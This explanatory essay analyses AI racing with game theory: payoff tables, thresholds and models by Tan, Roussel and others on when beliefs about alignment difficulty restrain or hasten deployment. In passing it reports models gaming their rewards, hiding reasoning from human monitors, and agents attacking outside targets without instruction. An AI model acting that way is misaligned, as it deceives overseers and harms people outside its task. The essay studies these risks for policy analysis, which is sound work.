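# How beliefs about alignment difficulty change the incentive to deploy AI first

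## The decision to deploy first and what "alignment is hard" can mean

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its makers and users want. Companies and states that compete to build powerful AI often describe this work as hard and unfinished, yet they go on competing. Believing that alignment is hard can make a competitor more or less willing to deploy its system before its rivals do. The effect depends on what the competitor means by "hard" and on what it expects to happen if it holds its system back. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the field that deals with this kind of problem.

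Anthropic and OpenAI faced such a choice in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. Staff have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model that writes a company's code or runs its experiments can do damage even if no customer ever uses it. Deploying a system therefore means releasing it or using it internally now, and holding it means doing neither while safety work continues.

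### Deploying and holding as a game

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic stories about AI risk, contains a simplified version of the choice. A company, NovaMind, is about to launch a system that will manage power grids, logistics and financial routing. Its closest competitor, Chronos AI, is weeks away from releasing a similar one, and regulators will probably standardise on whichever system gains early adoption. Skipping the full alignment work raises the risk that the system learns shortcuts that harm people. If both companies delay, they probably split the market with safer products, which is acceptable to both. If NovaMind delays alone, it loses nearly all the business. Its machine-learning chief ranks that as the worst result and rushing alone as the best.

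A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. If NovaMind expects Chronos to delay, its best response is to rush, because rushing alone is its favourite outcome. If it expects Chronos to rush, its best response is still to rush, because delaying alone is its worst outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Game theory can identify these equilibria, but it does not predict which one the friends will reach, and an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it.

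The prisoner's dilemma is famous for that last possibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor separates two bank robbers and invites each to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. An AI developer in a prisoner's dilemma ranks deploying alone first, both developers holding second, both deploying third and holding alone last. A rival's promise to hold does not remove the incentive to deploy, because deploying is still the best response to a rival that holds.

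The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one ranking, because a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the game to a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but a passing hare tempts each of them to leave. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two hunters who stay together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Holding corresponds to waiting for the stag. Waiting is the best response to a partner who waits, and chasing the hare is the best response to one who leaves, so the game has two equilibria. The better choice depends on how much a hunter trusts his partner. If he thinks his partner will stay with probability p, he expects 4p from waiting, compared with a certain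 3 from the hare, so he should wait only if p is above three quarters. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that which of the two games fits AI depends partly on how likely a disaster is.

When companies can choose when to deploy, preemption becomes possible, which means acting early because a rival would otherwise act first. For example, a company that would like to launch in June, after more testing, launches in March because it expects its competitor to launch in April. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats the AI race as a preemption game, in which the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

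The essay on the prisoner's dilemma compares such choices using a winner's gain, a loser's loss, a loss from disaster and a probability of disaster. With all losses written as positive numbers, the outcomes for one developer are as follows.

| Outcome | Payoff to the developer |
|---|---|
| It deploys first and its system is safe | gains W |
| A rival deploys first and the rival's system is safe | loses L |
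| The first system deployed fails and causes a disaster | loses D |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |

The failure probability, q, is the chance that a system deployed now is misaligned and causes the disaster. A developer that deploys while its rival holds gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. If W is 10, D is 100 and q is 5%, its average payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5.

The table relies on a strong simplification, also made in the essay, that the first system determines the outcome for everyone. Roussel and colleagues list a similar assumption among the limits of their model, since a loser might still build its own system and create a second risk. The letters also stand for one developer's estimates. L may be small for a company that expects to share the benefits of a rival's success, and enormous for a government that expects a rival state to dominate it.

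### Six beliefs behind one phrase

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the best-known attempt to measure how hard alignment is, defines difficulty as the complexity and effort required to guide an AI system's behaviour well enough to reduce the dangers of unaligned AI. At level 1, systems turn out aligned by default; at level 2, training on human feedback is enough; at level 6, developers must inspect a system's internal workings; and at level 10, alignment is impossible. The levels describe which techniques are needed and do not estimate any of the quantities above. For example, q may be low in a level 6 world if the developer has done everything that level requires, and high in a level 2 world if the developer is reckless. The sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, identifies reckless actors and poor oversight as a more pronounced source of danger at the easy end of the scale. It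 also separates the alignment problem from the "deployment problem", the question of whether people use aligned systems to reduce the risk.

When a developer says that alignment is hard, it may mean that *failure is likely if it deploys now*. This is a high q for a particular system with the safeguards it has today. The employees in Mills's report seem to hold this belief. Published figures usually cover something broader. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15% risk of catastrophe to a state that races, citing surveys in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. The 15% is a reasonable placeholder for the whole transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but it is weak evidence of the risk from one model on its release date.

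A different belief is that *failure would do great damage*, a high D. Roussel and colleagues separate this from the odds of failure by fixing the 15% and varying the damage, which they allow to exceed the value of a safe victory. People who agree on the odds can disagree widely on the damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other writers have human extinction in mind. The decision depends on the size of D relative to W and L. On this point, a reader of the essay on the prisoner's dilemma fairly objected that someone who expects safe AI to cure ageing may value winning about as highly as they fear disaster.

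"Alignment is hard" can also mean that *waiting reduces the risk only slowly*. Amodei thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) answered that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Two developers could agree exactly on q today and still disagree about how fast it falls.

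"Hard" can also mean that *safety slows development a lot*. The safety tax is the speed or performance that a developer gives up to make its system safer, for instance by testing longer or releasing in stages. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, largely to improve security and alignment. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes the delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* predicts that the effort needed to make progress and to check it will rise steeply at the higher levels of difficulty, although its discussion allows that AI assistance could reduce that effort.

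*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that if alignment work slows the growth of capability, every competitor will cut it to the minimum. It measures each competitor's security as its own capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a coefficient for the intensity of the rivalry. The conclusion follows from this formula, but the formula has no term for disaster, so fear of disaster cannot restrain competitors in the model.

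By "alignment is hard", some people mean that *developers would fail for the same reason*. Mills describes two problems with widely used methods: systems trained by trial and error learn to game their rewards, and advanced models increasingly hide the reasoning that human monitors rely on. According to Amodei, milder versions of OpenAI's worst incident, in which its agents attacked outside targets without instruction, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. When risk is correlated in this way, a developer that doubts its own system has reason to doubt its rival's too.

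Lastly, a developer may believe that *some developers are much worse at safety than others*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully a developer trains its model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Believing that some developers are worse at safety is a relative judgment, about how much safer one's own system is than a rival's, while an absolute judgment is about how likely any developer's system is to fail. The two often occur together. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* observes that the harder people think alignment is, the more they worry about unaligned systems in other hands. But one judgment does not imply the other. A developer can think q is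 40% for everyone, or 2% for itself and 10% for its rival.

Anyone who lumps these beliefs together will get the incentive wrong, because they can move it in different directions.

| Belief | Possible effect on the incentive to deploy first |
|---|---|
| Failure is likely now (high q) | Restrains a developer whose rival would also hold, and does much less if the rival will deploy anyway |
| Failure would be very costly (high D) | Restrains a developer that can prevent the disaster by holding, but may hurry one that expects a worse system to take its place |
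| Waiting helps slowly | Makes a short delay look pointless and a very long joint one more attractive |
| Safety costs much speed | Tempts close competitors to skimp on safety, while a developer far ahead can afford to pay |
| Everyone would fail for the same reason | Weakens the case for getting in ahead of a careless rival |
| Some developers are much worse | Gives a developer that thinks itself safer an extra reason to go first, the saviour premium |

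Formal work mostly omits this variety. Roussel and colleagues, for example, treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity. They expect differences in the players' beliefs about it to matter but leave them to future research.

### Restraint and haste

Most arguments about the race rest on one of two intuitions. The first is that the prospect of a big enough disaster restrains everyone. Tan, who thinks this fails for AI, calls the intuition widely held and traces it to the economics of investment, where waiting becomes more valuable when a mistake is costly and irreversible. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates it with several cities hauling huge wooden horses through their gates. Each is anxious to get its horse in before its enemies do, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that the other cities' hauling is a poor reason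 to join in, and that people can race hard even in a situation that does not reward racing.

The opposing intuition is that everyone speeds up for fear that a careless or hostile rival will build AI first. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a country that abstains cannot retaliate if the other side builds AI in secret and aligns it decently. Ash thinks deterrence works only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. Tan reaches a similar conclusion. In his model, the second mover has no chance of controlling the technology, so even a slim chance from moving first is better.

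The two sides disagree more about what holding back achieves than about how dangerous AI is. In Grace's analogy, a city that leaves its horse outside the gate avoids the soldiers inside it. The analogy fits less well if the disaster is shared, because soldiers from a neighbour's horse would then sack every city, including the one that refused its own. Ash assumes that somebody else will deploy anyway, so his argument is much weaker for a developer whose rival would hold back. In his second essay, Amodei expresses both intuitions in one sentence, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

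### An order of work

An analyst can use these steps to work out how a particular claim that "alignment is hard" affects the incentive to deploy.

1. Name the belief. A failed safety test may raise q for one system, for every system built the same way, or only for the developer that ran the test.
2. State what happens if the developer holds. The rival may hold too, deploy later, or deploy at once.
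3. Compute the case in which the risk is equal for all, using W, L, D and a single q.
4. Add relative judgments by giving each developer its own failure probability, and ask how each would know.
5. Add time: the speed that safety costs, the rate at which waiting lowers the risk, and how long a lead is likely to last.
6. Check the result against evidence, both from experiments in which people play such games and from past technological races.
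7. Choose what to disclose. A developer that publishes its doubts changes its rivals' beliefs as well as its own position, and "our methods do not work" may have a very different effect on them from "yours do not".

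## Working out the effect of a risk that all developers share

In the simplest case to compute, two developers face the same danger. Each has a system ready to deploy, and both agree that either system would fail with probability q. They choose at the same time whether to deploy or hold. If both deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters. If both hold, nothing happens. One developer's average payoffs, in terms of the winner's gain W, the loser's loss L and the shared loss D, are as follows.

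| Its choice | Rival holds | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| Deploy | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD |

### The threshold q*

If its rival holds, a developer does better by deploying than by holding when (1 − q)W > qD, which means q is below the threshold q* = W/(W + D). When q is above q*, a developer that trusts its rival to hold will hold too.

If the rival deploys, the shared loss qD appears in both of the developer's payoffs and cancels out when they are compared. Tan's argument rests on this cancellation effect. Deploying is then better than not deploying by (1 − q)(W + L)/2, because it gives the developer an even chance of turning a safe defeat into a safe victory. This advantage is positive at any risk of failure short of certainty, so deploying is the best response to a rival that deploys.

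*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the August 2026 essay, derives the same threshold. It assumes that the winner takes from the loser, so W equals L. If both are 1 and a disaster is nine times as bad as losing, q* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The game changes at that threshold, as the payoffs on either side show.

| Outcome for one developer | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
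| It deploys alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both deploy | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

When the risk is 5%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both deploy and get −0.45, though both would get 0 if they held. When the risk is 20%, they are in a stag hunt. A developer that deploys while its rival holds loses 1 on average, so both holding is an equilibrium, but so is both deploying.

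The threshold falls quickly as disaster gets worse. If D is 99 times W, q* is 1%. Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence needs a probability of doom well above 50% would be about right only if a disaster were no worse than victory is good. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and concludes that, given the laboratory chiefs' own views, an agreement with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms. That conclusion uses the executives' estimates of q but the essay's own ratio of D to W. An executive who valued victory as highly as he feared disaster would have a q* of 50%, so a 10% risk would not deter him.

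Neither L nor the odds of winning a joint race affect q*. A developer suffers L or enters a joint race only if its rival deploys, and q* compares two outcomes in which the rival holds. Fear of defeat, however strong, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The cost of losing and each developer's chance of winning both matter when the risk is very low, because they can produce a game called Deadlock, in which players prefer racing together to holding together. If losing costs nothing (L = 0, W = 1, D = 9), both developers prefer a joint race whenever q is below about 5%. If W and L are both 1 but one developer has a 90% chance of winning, that developer alone prefers a joint race whenever q is below about 8%, so an appeal to mutual benefit would not persuade it to hold.

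The assumption that only the first system matters has much larger effects. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause the disaster, holding might become the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose that the loser always deploys too, and that its system fails independently of the winner's. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, if its rival deploys now, a developer does better by holding once q exceeds one ninth (about 11%), because its own system would add a second chance of disaster. The game is then a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and about 11%. But if both systems would fail for the same reason, a second deployment adds no danger and the original result stands. The bad equilibrium is therefore most persistent when one deployment ends the race or when all developers' methods share the same flaw.

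### How sure a developer must be of its rival

A developer above q* needs to estimate how likely its rival is to deploy. If the rival holds, the developer gains qD − (1 − q)W by holding rather than deploying. If the rival deploys, the developer loses (1 − q)(W + L)/2 by holding. The developer should deploy if the probability that the rival deploys exceeds the first amount divided by the sum of the two.

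When W and L are both 1, the general formula for the critical probability simplifies to 1 − (1 − q)/(qD). At q = 20% and D = 9, the saving is 1 and the cost is 0.8, so the critical probability is 1/1.8, or about 56%.

| Failure probability | Deploy if the rival's chance of deploying exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 0 (always deploy) |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |

A developer that puts the risk at 15% should hold only if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will hold. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats the chances as even, should hold only if q is above 18%, nearly twice q*. When q is between 10% and 18%, restraint is possible, but a developer this unsure of its rival will not choose it.

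The loser's loss, L, matters again here. At q = 20%, raising L from 1 to 5 lowers the critical probability from 56% to 29%. Even in a stag hunt, a government that expects a rival's victory to be ruinous may deploy on a modest suspicion that the rival will. A worse disaster, meaning a higher D, has the opposite effect. At q = 15%, raising D from 9 to 99 raises the critical probability from 37% to 94%.

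A shared belief that alignment is hard, meaning a high q or a high D, therefore reduces the incentive to deploy first, but it does not remove the bad equilibrium. At q = 50%, each developer gets −4.5 if both deploy and −5 if it holds back while the other deploys. Two developers who both saw an even chance of disaster would therefore still deploy if each was sure the other was about to.

### Agreements that slow the race without stopping it

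In the game so far, nobody deploys AI if all developers hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that finishes first receives A and the other receives B, which is usually smaller. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because the resulting system is riskier.

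A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With c = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, joint restraint is an equilibrium, but a country still does better on average by accelerating if it thinks its rival is more than 47% likely to accelerate.

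Here what happens to the loser affects which game the countries are in, because it determines the gap between A and B. Even if both countries go slowly, one will finish second, and a country can reduce its chance of being that one by accelerating. The essay's finding that L does not affect the threshold therefore applies to an agreement to stop altogether, but not to an agreement to go more carefully, which is what many proposals for AI amount to.

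In an extended version, the two countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. Until it arrives, they earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 1, which gave a prisoner's dilemma above, and p is 0.9. Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium if the baseline pace earns a country about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone would. The interim returns matter more when AGI seems far away. They favor restraint only if careful development is more profitable in the meantime, and the opposite may be true for a company whose revenue depends on having the newest model.

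Roussel and colleagues also let the contest continue during a pause. In their model, a state that pauses works with maximum safety and has no chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that races moves faster but accepts a 15% risk of one. They measure losses against a safe win, which is worth 1. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, which combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research progress and national income.

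The results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following boundaries between these worlds when the loser gets nothing and capability strongly affects who wins.

| World | Cost of catastrophe if the states are evenly matched | Cost if the leader would win 90% of the time at equal pace |
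|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A capability gap can make a pause easier or harder to achieve. At a cost of 2, evenly matched states could agree to pause, but a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would race while the leader paused. At a cost of 5, evenly matched states need to trust each other to pause, whereas unequal ones both pause without trust. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does because it has little to gain from haste, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

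An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is, because cooperation helps both powers get the technology at about the same time and preserves the balance between them. But Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched. Both claims can be true, because such states may gain the most from a truce and also find it hardest to trust one.

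Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the essay's stag hunt, where holding is never the best response to a rival that deploys unless catastrophe is certain. The games differ because a developer that holds in the stag hunt has no chance of winning and thereby preventing catastrophe, while a state that pauses against an evenly matched, racing rival has an 18% chance of doing so.

That result depends on a pause removing all of the risk. Someone who believes that waiting helps only slowly might expect a pause to cut the risk from 15% to 12% for the same loss of speed, and racing would then remain attractive even if a catastrophe were considered much worse. The 15% figure is less of a problem, because in the simpler game with q*, a 15% risk makes joint restraint an equilibrium as long as a disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Many people who worry about extinction would readily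 accept that it is.

Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, along with opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These show that concern has spread. But the model needs a number for how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be relative to the harm of defeat or the benefit of victory, and none of this evidence provides one.

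### Does easy breakout make restraint impossible?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that an agreement could last. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that a lead of only months might be enough. A state could therefore start a secret crash programme and gain that advantage before anyone responded. He calls this "breakout" and thinks no arms control agreement would be stable while the technology is changing so fast, because breakout would be too easy.

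Aschenbrenner compares AI with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have overturned the balance by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first state to rebuild could dominate the rest. He thinks restraint on AI would resemble that world.

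Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will act on it. The incentive exists only when q is below q*. If a state puts q at 20% and thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, breaking out makes it worse off on average, even if its rival keeps every promise and never finds out. Secrecy and speed do not help, because the danger comes from the state's own unsafe system. Aschenbrenner's case for temptation therefore depends on the prize being very large relative to the disaster. If W were 3 and D still 9, q* would rise from 10% to 25%, and the same state would be tempted.

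The fear is harder to dismiss, because a state with no wish to break out may still deploy if it suspects that its rival will. The essay replies that a stag hunt calls for assurance and, strictly speaking, needs no enforcement, since neither side wants to break an agreement that it believes the other is keeping. This is correct, but assurance is much harder to achieve when breakout is easy. If the first violation could decide the outcome, a state must be confident beforehand that its rival will comply, and if L is large, it will tolerate very little doubt.

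Aschenbrenner would rather rely on a lead. If democratic allies were about two years ahead, he argues, they could use part of the lead to work on safety, and once their victory was clear, they could offer China a share of the benefits if it accepted common rules. He expects China to accept because it would know it could not win. The calculations above suggest some caution about this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning when developers move at the same pace still races unless the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is about 3.7 times the value of a safe victory. Sharing the benefits would lower that figure because it makes losing less bad.

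### Common mistakes

An analyst should first estimate q, W and D and see which game results, because assuming a prisoner's dilemma settles in advance whether joint restraint can be an equilibrium. Many analysts instead call every race a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* assigns capability races to that game and reserves the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

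Some races are not prisoner's dilemmas even at low risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. A single round is a Deadlock, and both players are happy to rush. But risk accumulates over the race. Two safe players can expect to earn 59 each in total, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster over the race exceeds about 13%.

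Another mistake is to treat a possible equilibrium as a likely one. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) describes mutual restraint on frontier AI as the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), also see AI competition as a stag hunt, in which the shared prize includes preventing mistakes such as an escalating conflict. They warn that poor communication breeds mistrust, which leads players in a stag hunt to give up on cooperation and take the smaller payoff they can get alone.

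Players who all want to cooperate may still disagree about how. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* points out that in games like the one about the two friends choosing a coffee shop, players may not reach any equilibrium, because each may go to their own favourite. Similarly, two AI developers could agree that a pause would be good, while one insists on limiting training and the other on limiting release.

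Promises to pause if others do may not solve this as easily as the theory suggests. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than getting them to pause unconditionally. A conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do.

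Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks identically, and so hold the same q. This simplifies the mathematics, but they acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the choices. Suppose that one developer puts q at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%, with W = L = 1 and D = 9 for both. The rival expects to do better by deploying, whatever the other does, so the cautious developer does better to deploy as well. Joint deployment is the only equilibrium, even though the cautious developer would have held if its rival had.

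Joint restraint therefore requires each developer's estimate of the risk to exceed the threshold calculated from its own W and D. In this example, evidence that raised the cautious developer's estimate from 20% to 50% would not change the outcome if its rival's estimate stayed at 5%. Evidence that raised the rival's estimate from 5% to 15% would make joint restraint an equilibrium, though the rival would still deploy unless it thought the cautious developer was at least 63% likely to hold off.

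## What changes when a rival will deploy anyway

A developer whose rival will deploy anyway cannot prevent deployment by holding back. It can only choose whether to try to deploy first or let the rival do so. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) builds its preemption model around this choice. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends as soon as one does. The state that deploys is the leader, and the other is the follower.

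### Why the shared loss cancels

Tan's V, the value of a safe system, corresponds to W, and Tan's π, the chance that the system is aligned, is 1 − q. Only the leader pays the investment cost, I. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Position | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader | (1 − q)W − qD − I |
| Follower | −qD |

The follower wins nothing because Tan assumes that the first state with AGI will dominate its rival in every field. It still bears the risk of disaster, since a failure of the leader's system would hit both states. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves (1 − q)W − I, with no D in it. D cancels even if the two states disagree about how bad a disaster would be, because each state uses its own value of D in both payoffs.

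Leading is better than following when the prize exceeds the preemption threshold, I/(1 − q), where I is the investment and 1 − q is the system's chance of success. If the investment is 1 and the chance of success is 80%, the threshold is 1/0.8, or 1.25, whether a disaster causes a loss of 10 or 1,000.

A higher q does raise the threshold, because success, and therefore the prize, is less likely. The threshold is 2 at a 50% chance of success and 10 at a 10% chance. A developer that is sure its rival will deploy is therefore restrained somewhat by believing that failure is likely, but not by believing that failure would be terrible.

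That restraint comes entirely from the investment cost, and a developer with a finished system has already spent most of it. If deploying costs only another 0.1, the prize needed to justify it is 0.125 at an 80% chance of success and 0.2 at a 50% chance. Fear of defeat lowers this threshold further. Tan's follower only misses the prize when a rival wins safely, but if it also lost L, the threshold would fall by L. With an investment cost of 1, an L of 1 and an 80% chance of success, a state would deploy for any prize above 0.25.

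In *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers published by the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that states race because they see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. His formulas need only a weaker assumption. They set the value of defeat at 0 and of disaster at −D, so a state can consider disaster far worse than defeat and still race, because letting its rival deploy first would not protect it from disaster.

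### The suicide region

Leading can be better than following and still have a negative expected payoff. On average, the leader breaks even only if the prize reaches (I + qD)/(1 − q), which Tan calls the survival threshold. In Tan's model, a planner who cared equally about both states would count the disaster twice, once for each state, and so would require a prize of (I + 2qD)/(1 − q). With I = 1 and D = 10, the three thresholds are as follows.

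| The prize must exceed this for... | 80% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| leading to be better than following | 1.25 | 2 |
| the leader to gain on average | 3.75 | 12 |
| the two states together to gain on average | 6.25 | 22 |

The suicide region lies between the preemption threshold and the leader's break-even point. For example, if the prize is 3 and the chance of success is 80%, the leader expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or −0.6, and the follower expects −2. Each state would rather lead than follow, but each would be better off if nobody deployed.

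A larger D widens this region. If D were 100, the leader would break even at a prize of 26.25, so the region would run from 1.25 to 26.25. The states would deploy for the same prizes as before, but many deployments that used to be worth the risk would now have a negative expected payoff.

If the prize is 5, the leader expects to gain 1 and the follower to lose 2. Deploying therefore makes sense for the leader but leaves the two states worse off in total. Tan concludes that a state that weighs its own losses correctly will still deploy too early. His planner counts only the two competitors, so including the rest of the world would widen the gap between the leader's choice and the planner's.

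### If a second system adds its own risk

D cancels because the follower cannot affect the danger. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, this requires that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing, and that if the first is aligned, all later ones are too.

Both requirements are open to doubt. Roussel and colleagues write that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises important challenges to the idea that winning brings a decisive advantage. The paper also argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which could arise at very different stages of AI development. For instance, people might misuse an aligned system, or a series of disruptions might wear down society's ability to respond. If so, a safe first deployment would not end the danger, and each further system could add to it.

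To see where the one-ninth threshold for two independent risks comes from, let W and L be 1, D be 9 and the investment cost be 0, and suppose the rival is deploying now. A developer that holds then gets −(1 − q) − 9q on average.

If the developer deploys too, it has an even chance of being first, so its possible gain and loss from the race average to zero. But now both systems must be safe. If they fail independently, both are safe with probability (1 − q)², and the developer's expected payoff is −9 × [1 − (1 − q)²].

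Compared with holding, deploying removes the expected loss from being beaten by a rival whose system is safe, which is (1 − q) × 1. It adds an expected loss of 9q(1 − q) from cases where the rival's system is safe and the developer's own is not. Dividing both amounts by 1 − q leaves 1 and 9q, so holding is better whenever q is above 1/9.

| Failure probability | Hold | Deploy, if only the first system matters | Deploy, if both systems matter |
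|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.40 | −0.45 | −0.88 |
| 20% | −2.60 | −1.80 | −3.24 |
| 50% | −5.00 | −4.50 | −6.75 |

At a 20% risk, then, a developer certain that its rival will deploy should hold back if its own system would add an independent risk, and should deploy otherwise.

The result weakens when the risks overlap. If a second deployment added only half as much danger, because the two systems shared some flaws or the winner could contain some failures, the developer should hold only if q is above 2/9, or 22%. If it added less than a ninth as much, deploying would always be better. Fear of defeat also raises the threshold, which is 43% with L at 5 and fully independent risks.

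*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three companies whose systems each add to the risk of catastrophe. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The baseline scenario covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If all three companies devote 50%, the probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%. If one cuts its share almost to zero, the others reduce theirs to 35% and the probability falls to 57%.

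One company's restraint therefore does some good in Gan's model, but no company chooses it, because speed improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize and its rivals bear part of the damage from the extra risk. In a catastrophe, each company loses only its stake in the industry, so executives who feared for their lives would have a stronger reason to slow down than the companies in the model do. The 75% is an assumption made for the scenario, not an estimate.

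### What holding back achieves

Tan's argument and the case for restraint make different assumptions about what happens when a developer holds. Tan's preemption threshold compares leading with following a rival that deploys, leaving out the possibility that both states keep holding. Suppose a state that holds gets 0 if its rival also holds. Inside the suicide region the leader's payoff is negative, so a state that expects its rival to hold does better by holding too. The region then has the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. If the investment cost is zero, the states are in this region exactly when q is above q*.

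Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. He assumes that a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so waiting is worth about 0. He finds that a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + qD)/(1 − q), where q is now the chance that the strike fails to disarm the enemy. This is the same formula as the leader's break-even point in the AGI race. Deterrence works in the nuclear standoff but fails in the AGI race because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will wait if the state waits, and that an AGI rival will deploy anyway.

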